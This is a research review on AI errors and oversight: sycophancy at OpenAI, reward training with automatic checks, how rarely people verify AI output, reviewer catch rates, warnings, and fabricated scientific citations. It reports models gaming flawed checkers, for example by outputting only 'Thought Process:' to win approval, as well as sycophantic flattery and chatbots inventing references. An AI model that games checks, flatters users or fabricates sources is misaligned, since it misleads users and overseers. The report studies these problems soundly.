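OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems such as hallucination, deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also promised to give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try certain updates early, and announce even small changes. OpenAI was candid about the decision but gave no measurements, so outsiders can't tell how much of the shift came from the thumbs-up signal. It called its explanation an early assessment.

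### Rewards from automatic checks

In mathematics and programming, developers can replace human approval with an automatic check, and flattery doesn't help a response pass it. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes checks that compare a response with a known solution or run its code against tests. Wen and colleagues also trained models this way, rewarding correctness. These models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

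Automatic checks make mistakes too. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of them. In mathematics, programs that compare answers with a key rarely accept wrong answers, but they reject about 7% to 14% of correct ones, for instance because the model wrote 1/2 where the key has 0.5. Test suites for code accept wrong programs more often, because they cover only some possible inputs. AI judges also tend to accept too many answers. In one mathematics test, a judge accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones.

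How much harm these errors do depends mainly on whether the model can learn to trigger them. If errors are random, they weaken the training signal by a factor of

J = φ − ψ,

where φ and ψ are again the chances that the check accepts a correct and a wrong answer. With φ = 0.9 and ψ = 0.3, the signal has 60% of its full strength, so learning is slower but still moves in the right direction. One model reached 72% on a mathematics test even though the researchers had reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions. With correct rewards it reached 76%. Some other models tolerated much less noise.

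A checker's errors are far more damaging when the model can trigger them. In an experiment on arithmetic, researchers made the checker accept wrong answers that contained the word "python". After training, the model's accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. In another study, an AI judge tended to approve anything that began like a reasoned answer, and after training, 94% of the model's outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

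Ordinary weak tests may do less harm than these cases suggest. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained the same small model on 250 programming tasks, using either the original tests (about three per task) or about 105 extra tests per task. The weaker tests made the training reward look 8.4 percentage points better, but the two versions differed by only 0.2 points on new tasks. A developer who watched only the training reward would therefore have overestimated the model's progress. About half of the wrongly rewarded programs that Zhang examined contained real bugs, but the model had made such mistakes before training and did not make them more often as training went on. The experiment used models with at most 1.5 billion parameters and fairly short training, so larger models might still learn to exploit gaps in the tests.

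A check also covers only what somebody has specified. Even a proof checker verifies only the formal statement it receives, which may not be the problem its author had in mind. Advice, essays and most everyday questions have no answer key or set of tests. Some developers therefore let a model grade itself, for example by treating its most common answer as correct. Gupta and Joshi describe a training run of this kind in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps, while the reward kept rising.

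A limited number of outside checks can prevent collapse. In one study, researchers supplied correct answers for 20% of the problems, which prevented collapse when they selected the problems deliberately but not when they chose them at random.

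## How often people check and what they miss

Once a model is in use, its answers are usually checked by the person who reads them, if at all. Most people say they check AI outputs, but logs and observation suggest they check only a small share.

### What people say

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 US adults. About 950 used generative AI, and 890 people gave usable answers to an open question about whether, why and how they check its results. Of these, 75% said they check at least sometimes, including 13% who always do, and 24% said they check rarely or never.

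These figures are percentages of people, whereas coverage is the percentage of outputs that get checked. Someone who checks one answer in 50 can truthfully say they check "sometimes". If 75% of people checked one answer in ten, the rest checked none, and everyone received the same number of answers, coverage would be 7.5%.

People also meant different things by checking. Some reviewed the answer's grammar, tone or relevance. Only 25% mentioned comparing the answer with another source, although others may have done so without saying so. Those who didn't check often said their tasks were unimportant or they trusted the AI, in some cases because it had worked well for them so far. Others wanted to save time. One wrote, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

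Another 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious or absurd, or contradicts what they know. People who do this check the errors that are easiest to notice and skip the plausible ones. If 30 of 100 wrong answers look odd, a person who checks only those will accept the other 70, even if every check is correct. Experience won't correct the habit, because the person finds only errors that looked odd. Kelley and colleagues give a similar warning about errors that users can't easily spot.

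### What people do

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the web browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary that appears above the search results. People clicked on a source cited in the summary in about 1% of visits to these pages. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% when there was no summary, and ended their browsing session after 26% of visits, compared with 16% when there was no summary.

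The differences remained after the researchers allowed for individual habits and the wording of the search, but an observational study can't show that the summaries caused them. The 1% also doesn't directly measure coverage, because many searches are too trivial to need a check and some users may have checked an answer with another search. Still, even if every click on a source or search result were a check, those clicks would cover only about 9% of visits.

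People rarely open sources even when their task is to judge accuracy. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) had 12 students assess answers from nine chatbots, without telling them to look at the references. Students gave the most attention to ChatGPT's references, but hovered over only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Satisfaction was mostly above 4 out of 5, even for some chatbots with poorer references. The study is small, and students who already knew an answer had less need to open a source.

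A different layout may not be enough to change this. *Seeing to Think?* (2026) compared several ways of displaying sources, including a sidebar and previews that open under the mouse. The layout affected how people explored the citations, but in every version they opened the full text less than once per round.

Chat logs provide less complete evidence. Anthropic's *AI Fluency Index* (2026) examined 9,830 conversations with Claude from one week in January 2026. About 12% of them produced a document, code or similar output. In these conversations, users were 14.7 percentage points more likely to clarify their goal than in the others, but 3.7 points less likely to check facts and 3.1 points less likely to question Claude's reasoning. Users may question work less when it looks finished. But they may also have checked it outside the chat, by running the code or showing the document to a colleague,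 which the logs would not record.

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) planted plausible misinformation in a chatbot's answers and recorded how 77 people used the chatbot. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews this research and reports that people who relied too heavily on the chatbot often copied whole paragraphs and skipped reading the task at the start. Some hesitated over the misinformation but still accepted it.

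### What reviewers catch

When reviewing is the whole task, people check every output, and the remaining question is how many errors they catch. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people review figures on greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong. Each participant saw ten tables and accepted or rejected one figure in each. The results cover the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

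Participants made the right decision about two-thirds of the time, while someone who rejected every figure would have been right 57% of the time. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong place in the table. They caught only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for reporting emissions, even though a summary of those rules appeared on every screen.

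Beck and colleagues also tested what makes people better or worse at this task:

- **Early errors.** For half of the participants, the first three figures were all wrong, and for the other half they were all right. This made no meaningful difference to how they judged the later ones.
- **Pay.** A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% had no meaningful effect either. It may have been too small, or participants may have lacked knowledge rather than motivation.
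- **The duty to correct.** Some participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but also raised fewer false alarms. Their overall accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and this small difference disappeared in a fuller analysis.
- **Attitudes.** People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. Attitude was the strongest predictor of performance, but the researchers did not assign it at random. Making people more sceptical might not have the same effect.

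Requiring people to correct errors therefore made them more willing to accept figures, but not less accurate overall. That is still harmful where a missed error does more damage than a false alarm, as it often does in medicine or accounting. A form that required as much effort to accept a figure as to reject it would remove the incentive to accept.

Experts miss many errors too. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience scored 12 educational videos on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's scores and reasons and said how much they agreed. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones that differed by at least two points on a five-point scale. They told the raters to verify the AI's scores and not to copy them, but did not mention the planted errors.

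The raters caught the 26 planted errors in 44% of cases, where catching an error meant disagreeing with the score. They also disagreed with 10% of the AI's correct scores. They caught larger errors more often, but still only 55% of the time when the planted score was at the opposite end of the scale. Teaching quality is partly a matter of opinion, and the raters' own scores agreed only moderately, so some misses may reflect differences in taste.

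The raters gave their own scores before they saw the AI's, and they rarely changed them, whether the AI's score was a planted error (21% of cases) or correct (17%). Dong and colleagues take this as a sign that people can recognise a problem without acting on it, but keeping their own score was often the right response to a planted error.

### Why rare errors get through

Errors were common in both experiments. More than half of the emissions figures that counted were wrong, as were about a quarter of the AI scores used to measure the raters' performance. A good model makes far fewer mistakes on many everyday tasks. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research showing that human inspectors miss a larger share of targets when the targets are rare, so the catch rates above may be too high for such tasks.

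People miss errors partly because their attention fades when there is seldom anything to find. American Banker's *Another potential AI problem* calls this automation complacency. Reviewers come to trust a system that is usually right, which has long been a problem in aviation, healthcare and the military. "People just aren't great at boring vigilance tasks," Patrick Hall of George Washington University told the newspaper.

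False alarms are another reason. Suppose a reviewer catches 44% of errors and wrongly suspects 10% of correct outputs, as the raters of the teaching videos did. If 250 of 1,000 outputs are wrong, the reviewer has 110 justified suspicions and 75 unjustified ones. If only 10 are wrong, the reviewer has about 4 justified suspicions and 99 unjustified ones. A reviewer who finds that 96% of these suspicions are unjustified has good reason to become less suspicious, and will then miss more of the remaining errors.

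Reviewers may also lose the skill they need. *The Institutional Window* (2026) models this by assuming that people learn from dealing with an AI's failures and lose skill when they leave the work to it. To keep their skill, they must stay engaged in at least this share of cases:

γ / (φπ + γ),

where π is the AI's failure rate, φ the speed of learning and γ the speed of forgetting. If people learn ten times as fast as they forget, they must stay engaged in half of all cases when the AI fails 10% of the time, and in 91% when it fails 1% of the time. The requirement is less strict if people also learn from checking correct outputs, but it still rises as the AI improves unless they learn just as much from those.

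Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School add an argument about pay. They conclude that it becomes harder and more costly to motivate people to oversee an AI as the AI becomes more reliable, according to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves a more general version. Suppose that the AI is wrong with probability p and that an attentive reviewer catches a share q of its errors. The final output is then correct with probability

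1 − p(1 − q).

Without any effort from the reviewer, it is correct with probability 1 − p, so the effort adds only pq. If the employer pays a bonus B for each correct output, and the effort is worth c to the reviewer, checking pays for the reviewer only if

B × p × q ≥ c.

If checking takes effort worth $1 and catches 60% of errors, the bonus must be at least $17 when the AI is wrong 10% of the time, $167 when it is wrong 1% of the time, and $1,667 when it is wrong 0.1% of the time. The employer would pay this bonus for almost every output, because almost every output is correct even if nobody checked it. The cost provably grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero, as long as pay depends only on observed accuracy.

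By the same arithmetic, an employer could spend less by planting errors for reviewers to catch. If it plants errors in 5% of outputs and pays $33 for each one caught, an attentive reviewer earns about $1 per output on average, however rare the AI's own errors are. The employer would also have to penalise false alarms, or the reviewer could flag everything to collect every payment.

The argument assumes that reviewers respond only to pay and effort, but many also care about their reputation or the quality of their work. Their beliefs about the AI also matter. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models how workers who misjudge an AI's ability put in the wrong amount of effort, which affects whether a better AI leads to better results. The failure of the bonus in the emissions experiment doesn't settle the question, because errors there were frequent and only the top 10% of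 participants could earn the bonus.

### When a check is worth the user's time

People who use AI for their own work face a similar trade-off, even without an employer. Suppose that a check takes c minutes and catches a share d of errors, and that each error it misses costs L minutes later. If the AI's error rate is e, a check saves e × d × L minutes on average. It is worth making if

e > c / (d × L).

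If a check takes 2 minutes and catches 60% of errors, and an error wastes 60 minutes of the user's time, the threshold is 2 / (0.6 × 60) = 5.6%. If the error also wastes other people's time, for a total loss of 300 minutes, the threshold falls to 1.1%. The table gives the thresholds for other catch rates, again for a 2-minute check.

| Catch rate | Error costs 60 minutes | Error costs 300 minutes |
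|---|---|---|
| 30% | 11.1% | 2.2% |
| 60% | 5.6% | 1.1% |
| 90% | 3.7% | 0.7% |

Between the two thresholds, skipping the check saves the user time, but the people who later rely on the document lose more time than the user saves. At an error rate of 3%, the check takes the user 2 minutes and saves them 1.1 minutes on average, so it makes sense for them to skip it, even though checking would save other people another 4.3 minutes.

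A better model can increase the number of escaped errors. If a model is wrong 6% of the time, a user who follows the 5.6% rule checks every answer, and errors escape in 2.4% of answers. If a new version is wrong only 5% of the time, the same user stops checking, and all 5% escape. The user still loses less time, an average of 3 minutes per answer instead of 3.4. But the losses to everyone else roughly double, and they don't return to their earlier level until the model's error rate drops to 2.4%.

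False alarms raise the threshold. If a check wrongly flags 10% of correct answers, and each false alarm takes 10 minutes to resolve, the first threshold rises from 5.6% to 8.1%.

Users rarely know the error rate for the question they are asking. They can more easily judge how serious an error would be, so it makes sense to check a medicine dose more often than a film recommendation. The survey respondents who skip checks on unimportant tasks are following the same logic. Faster checks are also worth doing at lower error rates. If the check took 20 seconds instead of 2 minutes, the threshold for an error that wastes 60 minutes would be 0.9%.

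### Warnings

A general warning is easy to put next to every answer and takes seconds to read, but it doesn't tell users which answer is wrong. In the survey, people disliked statements that AI makes mistakes and preferred instructions to double-check the results. Some also wanted to know how to check.

Vicente and Matute tested warnings in three experiments, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*. Participants classified images of invented tissue samples as positive or negative, depending on whether most cells were dark or light. A supposed AI advised them on the first 60 samples. It was wrong on ten of them, all with the same 60-to-40 mix of colours, and right on the rest. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI. The table shows how often they misclassified samples with the mix that the AI got wrong. The figures for the second experiment are averages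 of two groups of equal size.

| Experiment | What participants were told | Errors with the AI on | Errors with the AI off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | 20% of its advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| 1 | 80% of its advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| 1 | Nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| 2 (198 people) | AI can be biased and make errors | 17% | 14% |
| 2 | No warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3 (243 people) | AI can be biased and make errors | 32% | 15% |
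| 3 | No warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3 | Same warning, but no AI advice at any point | 4% | 6% |

The first two experiments suggest that a warning can help a good deal. In the first experiment, stating the error rate worked better than saying nothing, though the difference was statistically significant only in the second half of the AI-assisted phase. Whether the warning said "20% wrong" or "80% correct" made no significant difference. The warnings did not make people noticeably worse on samples where the AI was right.

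The third experiment repeated the general warning from the second with a similar procedure, but this time the warning made no significant difference while the AI was on. It may have helped after the AI was turned off, when the unwarned group still made significantly more errors than people who had never used the AI, while the warned group did not. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly, so this is weak evidence that the warning reduced later errors.

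The third experiment also shows overreliance, which means accepting an AI output that one should have rejected or examined. People who worked alone misclassified 4% of these samples, while those with an AI misclassified about a third. Most of the people with an AI had noticed that it made mistakes, and on average they estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true rate of 17%. They still followed it on samples they could probably have classified correctly themselves.

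Other research on general warnings is also discouraging. Blanchard and colleagues describe a randomised trial in which the message "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another study, a warning made people trust AI less in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims. Descriptions of where an AI tends to fail look more promising, since they helped people detect its errors in experiments on three kinds of task.

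### Highlighted passages and sources

*Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) describes an experiment by the consulting firm Accenture and MIT in which 140 Accenture employees wrote summaries from ChatGPT outputs. One group saw highlights that marked correct passages, possible errors and omissions, another saw only the possible errors and omissions marked, and a third saw no highlights. The fullest highlighting helped people find more errors and omissions but slowed them down. Marking only possible errors and omissions seemed to offer the best balance. Chakraborty, an Accenture executive, gives no figures for errors, time or false alarms, so the size of the benefit is unclear.

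Highlighting can also make people more cautious without making them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) gave 400 people AI advice on logic and estimation problems. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the study tested a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words with high model uncertainty, and advice that only implied the answer. Each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but people generally did not get better at using good advice and rejecting bad advice. Some became more confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't have, or after ignoring it when it was right.

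Highlights come from a check that can itself miss errors. If a tool marks only passages where the model has low confidence, it leaves errors made with high confidence unmarked, and readers may assume that unmarked passages are correct.

A highlight is more useful if it points to evidence. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested citations that let readers see how a chatbot had derived a claim from data. In two online experiments, these citations tended to make people rate correct claims as more accurate than they did without an explanation. When the display also highlighted inconsistencies, people rated incorrect claims as less accurate. A remedy needs both effects, so that it exposes errors without casting doubt on correct answers. But the researchers are cautious about the effect's practical importance and have not yet shown that it leads to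 better decisions.

Sources also appear to work better than explanations. Blanchard and colleagues cite experiments by Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) in which explanations alone made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers, while sources reduced their reliance on incorrect ones. A source makes checking easier, but the reader still has to open it, and the Google data suggest that few people do. Displaying the relevant evidence next to the claim removes the need to open the source.

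### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

People can also write down their own answer before they see the AI's, so that the AI can't influence it. They can then look again at the items where the two answers differ.

There is little evidence on how many more errors people catch when they score the work themselves before seeing the AI's scores. The raters of the teaching videos worked this way and caught 44% of the planted errors, with false alarms on 10% of the correct scores. But Dong and colleagues had no comparison group that saw the AI's scores from the start, so their study can't show whether such a group would have caught fewer. After the raters saw the AI's real scores, the average error in their own scores, measured against the reference scores, fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points. Some of this improvement may come from practice, and it was smaller when the researchers used reference scores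 that did not draw on the AI's comments.

Vicente and Matute's results suggest that answering before seeing the AI's answer could help most when the AI is wrong. People who classified the tissue samples without the AI were right 96% of the time on the samples where it misled the others. If the others had answered first, they would probably have reached the right answer before seeing the AI's wrong one. They could still have changed it, as many participants did in Glickman and Sharot's experiment with the faces.

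The main disadvantage is the time it takes, because the user does the work the AI was meant to save. Suppose an independent judgement takes 10 minutes and catches 90% of errors. By the formula above, it is worthwhile only if the AI's error rate is above 18.5% for an error that wastes 60 minutes, or above 3.7% for one that wastes 300. The method therefore suits quick judgements and decisions with serious consequences better than long reports.

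People can also miss errors because they lack the knowledge to recognize them. One of the teaching videos placed DNA copying in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 raters accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they judged it alone, while the AI flagged the mistake.

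## Fabricated references in the scientific literature

A growing number of scientific papers contain fabricated references (citations to works that do not exist), even though checking that a cited paper exists only takes a search for its title. Databases cover most of the scholarly literature, so researchers can count these errors across millions of papers, while false statements in ordinary text are much harder to count.

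### From a chatbot to later papers

Ben Williamson, who co-directs a research centre at the University of Edinburgh, discovered that other scholars were citing an article he had never written, "Education Governance and Datafication", credited to him and Nelli Piattoeva. Digital Humanities Now's *Tracing the social half-life of a zombie citation* describes how he followed the article's citations through Google Scholar and found a growing number of papers that treated it as real.

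Spennemann later analysed the same reference and concluded, according to Digital Humanities Now's *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, that chatbots build such references in predictable ways from real authors, journals, dates and keywords. Several people may therefore have independently been given a reference to the same non-existent article by a chatbot, so the number of papers that cite it doesn't show how often one author copied it from another.

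Chatbots have produced many fabricated references. In *GhostCite*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models for references on 40 computer science topics. Depending on the model, they could not match between 14% and 95% of the references to real papers. They also surveyed 94 researchers. About 42% admitted to pasting ready-made reference entries into their papers without checking them, and 17% of those who used AI had cited papers it suggested without reading them. Of the 30 respondents who answered as peer reviewers, 77% did not check references thoroughly and 80% had never suspected a fake one. The survey is small, and respondents may have understated their bad habits.

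Reviewers who miss fabricated references have a practical excuse, because checking citations by hand is slow. When Xu and colleagues checked 2,530 suspicious citations this way, a team of 16 needed about a month. If they did nothing else in that time, each citation took about one person-hour.

### The audit of 111 million references

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) made the largest count of fabricated references, in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities), and from PubMed Central, an archive of peer-reviewed biomedical articles.

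They first searched for the cited titles in an index built from two large databases and found 95.1% of them. A language model then removed references to non-academic sources and repaired badly extracted titles, leaving 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they searched Google Scholar for the remaining titles.

A title without a match may still belong to a real work that the databases don't cover. Zhao and colleagues therefore used the years before chatbots as a baseline. The unmatched share had stayed roughly constant until late 2022, so they treated any later increase as fabrication:

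estimated fabricated share = unmatched share now − unmatched share before chatbots.

Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 references had no match before chatbots and 140 have none now. The estimate is then 40 fabricated references per 10,000, but the method doesn't identify which of the 140 are fabricated. The table shows the actual estimates for August 2025.

| Source of the papers | Fabricated share of references | Fabricated references that month |
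|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 0.27% | 8,140 |

Zhao and colleagues estimated a total of 146,932 fabricated references for 2025, assuming that the trend continued to December. Almost two-thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, where they checked a random 10% of papers and apparently scaled up the result.

Subtracting the baseline removes errors that stay constant over time, such as flaws in text extraction, but not changes unrelated to chatbots. If authors in 2025 cited more works that the databases don't cover or had not yet added, the estimate would be too high. It would be too low if many fabricated references use a real paper's title, because the audit compared only titles. Zhao and colleagues consider their figure a lower bound, but that holds only if the baseline would have stayed the same without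 chatbots.

There is good evidence that chatbots caused much of the increase. On arXiv, fields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing also had more fabricated references (a correlation of 0.44), as did individual papers with more of these signs. This evidence doesn't establish where any particular fabricated reference came from.

The fabricated references are spread thinly across papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. This pattern suggests that authors accept a few bad suggestions among many good ones. It also makes spot checks unreliable. If one of a paper's 40 references is fake, a reviewer who looks up five at random has a one-in-eight chance of finding it.

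### What moderation and peer review remove

Moderators at arXiv screen submissions but don't systematically check reference lists. Zhao and colleagues compared accepted papers with 30,981 rejected manuscripts. By August 2025, about 2.2% of the references in rejected manuscripts were fabricated, several times the rate in accepted papers. Rejecting weak manuscripts therefore keeps some fabricated references off the site, but an estimated 78.8% of fabricated references still appeared there.

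Peer review removed even fewer of these references. The researchers traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions and found that 85.3% of the unmatched references remained. The method doesn't classify individual references as real or fabricated, so some that remained may be real works that authors rightly kept, and the rate for fabrications alone could be somewhat different.

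If peer review stops 14.7% of fabricated references, it does little to limit copying. By the formula r = k(1 − vd), the chain of copies would die out only if later authors copied each fabricated reference fewer than 1.17 times on average, compared with fewer than 1 time without peer review. Nobody knows the real average. Many fabricated references may never spread, while a few, such as Williamson's, turn up repeatedly.

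More prestigious journals are only somewhat protected against fabricated references. In PubMed Central, the top tenth of journals by impact had markedly fewer fabricated references, and the bottom tenth had markedly more. Between these extremes, the rate varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

Sometimes the supposed author notices a fabricated reference. Naddaf and Quill, in *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, describe how Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who studies fabricated papers, received an automatic message that a dental journal had cited him. He didn't recognise the work, though its title resembled that of a preprint he had posted in 2021 and never formally published. This kind of check works only if the reference names a real person who reads such messages.

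### How a non-existent paper enters Google Scholar

Google Scholar lists the papers it finds and, as Information Matters explains, also collects the references inside them. If several papers cite a non-existent article, that article can appear in the search results with no document to open.

In *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) found an entry for "Distraction-based attack prompts", supposedly a 2024 paper from the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The listed authors had published no such paper there, and a search for similar titles found nothing. At least two later papers cite it.

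In the survey by Xu and colleagues, 73% of respondents took their references from Google Scholar's "Cite" button. An author who finds a listing for a non-existent paper there can export a formatted reference to it without using a chatbot. A fabricated reference is therefore evidence that the author didn't open the source, but it doesn't prove that the author used AI.

Ordinary mistakes spread the same way. Xu and colleagues found the same garbled title of a real paper in 16 papers. Sakai and colleagues found that a wrong identifier in Google Scholar and another database had passed into hundreds of later citations.

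Google Scholar can list a non-existent article simply because other papers cite it, so a person who treats the listing as confirmation is relying on the same papers that contain the error. Zhao and colleagues found that references that match no publication but appear in Google Scholar as citations have increased steeply since 2024.

The problem also affects their audit. They accepted a title as real if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it, so the most widely copied fabrications could count as valid. Opening the document on the publisher's site or in an archive avoids this error, since a paper doesn't appear there just because others have cited it.

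### Audits that confirm individual references

In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published an audit in The Lancet that looked for individual fabricated references in about 2.5 million biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. They compared each reference with the official record for its identifier and searched four databases for titles that didn't match the record. If none of the databases contained the title, they classified the reference as fabricated.

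CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that an audit found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. About one paper in 2,828 contained at least one in 2023. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 between January and mid-February 2026. Of the references the detection system labelled as fabricated, 91% really were. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026) reports that publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers by the time of the audit. Some of those papers were only weeks old, but most had been public for much longer.

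The two large audits give very different estimates of the scale of the problem. For PubMed Central, Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 fabricated references in August 2025 alone, twice as many as Topaz and colleagues found in over three years of papers from the same archive. Part of the gap comes from what each team examined. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) explains that the Lancet audit by Topaz and colleagues covered only references with a DOI (a permanent identifier for publications) or a PubMed number. This excluded nearly a quarter of all references, and a fabricated reference is probably less likely than a real one to have a working identifier. Practical Neurology also notes that the team did not measure how many fabrications its system missed. The Lancet figure is therefore best read as a minimum, while the estimate by Zhao and colleagues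 could be too high or too low.

Sakai and colleagues checked 17,842 papers from three conferences on computational linguistics. A program flagged references whose titles it couldn't find in databases, and the researchers then searched for those references by hand. They confirmed fabricated references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025. At the last of the conferences, EMNLP 2025, 3.7% of papers contained fabricated references. Xu and colleagues used a similar method on 56,381 papers about AI and computer security. The table shows the share of papers with at least one confirmed bad reference.

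| Audit | Field | Earlier share | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Biomedicine | 0.04% (2023) | 0.36% (early 2026) |
| Sakai and colleagues | Computational linguistics | 0.28% (2024) | 2.59% (2025) |
| Xu and colleagues | AI and computer security | 0.89% (2020–2024) | 1.61% (2025) |

The rows are not directly comparable, but all three teams found an increase. Xu and colleagues also counted real papers cited under a badly wrong title. People made that mistake long before chatbots, which helps explain the team's high starting figure.

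Both large audits found the steepest rise in fabricated references from mid-2024, about a year and a half after ChatGPT's release. Topaz and colleagues attribute the delay to the months that journals take to publish a paper. This can't explain the same delay on preprint servers, where papers appear soon after submission. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people first used chatbots to polish their writing and began collecting references with them only when search and research tools became available.

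### When the detector is wrong

A program that looks for fabricated references can itself make many errors. In January 2026 İlter reported that 17% of the citations in 50 survey papers about language models led to no existing work. He withdrew the figure in November, after a reader asked how it fitted with the paper's other numbers. İlter (2026) describes what he found when he looked again in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

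The program read the references from PDF files. When the extraction lost the space after a DOI, the program read the next word as part of the DOI, found no match, and recorded a fabrication. It also treated pieces of tables as references and extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers. None of the 939 citations it classified as non-existent was a fabrication. Of these, 652 were real works that a corrected program could verify automatically, and 208 corresponded to no reference in the papers.

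İlter then read the references from the authors' original source files and found 13 fabrications among 9,012 references, or 0.14%. The first audit had missed all 13, and nine were in papers from which it had extracted nothing. Eleven came from two papers, so a different sample of 50 could easily have given a noticeably higher or lower rate. No second person checked his verdicts, which he had prepared with the help of an AI assistant.

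Extraction errors of this kind affect the other audits less, because Zhao and colleagues subtract a baseline that contains similar errors, and the conference studies relied on people to confirm what a program had flagged. Without that checking, the flags would have been misleading. Xu and colleagues confirmed 29% of their flagged citations, while Sakai and colleagues confirmed a fabrication in 10% of their flagged papers. In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) examined computing education papers and confirmed only 30 of 464 candidates, or 6%. Many of their false leads came from errors in the publisher's records that were not in the papers themselves.

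Badalova and Mayr tested five free tools on 104 references they had verified by hand. Thirty-three of the references had serious problems, including wrong authors, wrong identifiers and complete fabrication.

| Tool | Catch rate | Correct references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 97% | 51% |
| CheckIfExist | 94% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | 88% | 39% |
| HalRef | 73% | 75% |
| HalluCiteChecker | 55% | 28% |

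At these rates, RefChecker would raise about 20 false alarms on a paper with 40 correct references. The test used only three documents, so the rates may differ elsewhere. But an editor who rejected papers because of these flags would reject many papers with no fabricated references.

Papers with more flagged references are more likely to contain a fabricated one, because extraction errors rarely cause many flags in the same reference list. In the study by Sakai and colleagues, only 5% of papers with one flag contained a fabrication, compared with 61% of papers with four flags and all ten papers with nine or more. If the researchers had checked only papers with at least three flags, they would have examined 168 papers instead of 2,950. But they would have found only 96 of the 295 affected papers, because most of those had just one or two flags.

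### References that are partly real

Nine of İlter's 13 fabrications combined elements of real publications. One had the correct identifier of the well-known paper "Self-Refine", but with invented authors and "with GPT-4" added to the title. Looking up the identifier leads to a real paper, which makes the reference seem valid.

Checking a single detail can miss a fabricated reference. Data School's *How we investigated ghost references in academic articles* (2026) describes an investigation of 136,471 articles in which the team first tested whether each DOI existed and ignored any mismatch with the rest of the reference. Among the 30 fabricated references that Denny and colleagues confirmed, 17 combined a real title with false details, always including at least one invented author. Most of these 17 would have passed an audit that compared only titles.

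The proportion of complete fabrications varies between studies. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) cites an analysis by Ansari of 100 hallucinated references in papers from a large AI conference, 66 of which were complete fabrications. İlter's automatic author comparison flagged only two of his nine mixed references, although comparing authors as well as titles should help. In five other cases, the program did not find the real paper because the title had changed too much, and he identified these references only by reading the entries.

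### Whether the rise has continued

The most recent studies suggest that the problem persisted into the first half of 2026. Denny and colleagues confirmed three fabricated references in papers from the main computing education conference in 2025 and 17 in 2026. These numbers are small, and 13 of the 17 came from four papers. Badalova and Mayr report that the organisers of ACL 2026 found citations to non-existent works in more than 100 accepted papers during final checks. Sakai and colleagues had found 86 affected papers at the previous year's meeting, but the two searches used different methods.

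In the Lancet audit, the number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose from about 4 in 2023 to 51.3 at the end of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026. The last increase is small, but it covers only a few weeks, so it is weak evidence that growth was slowing.

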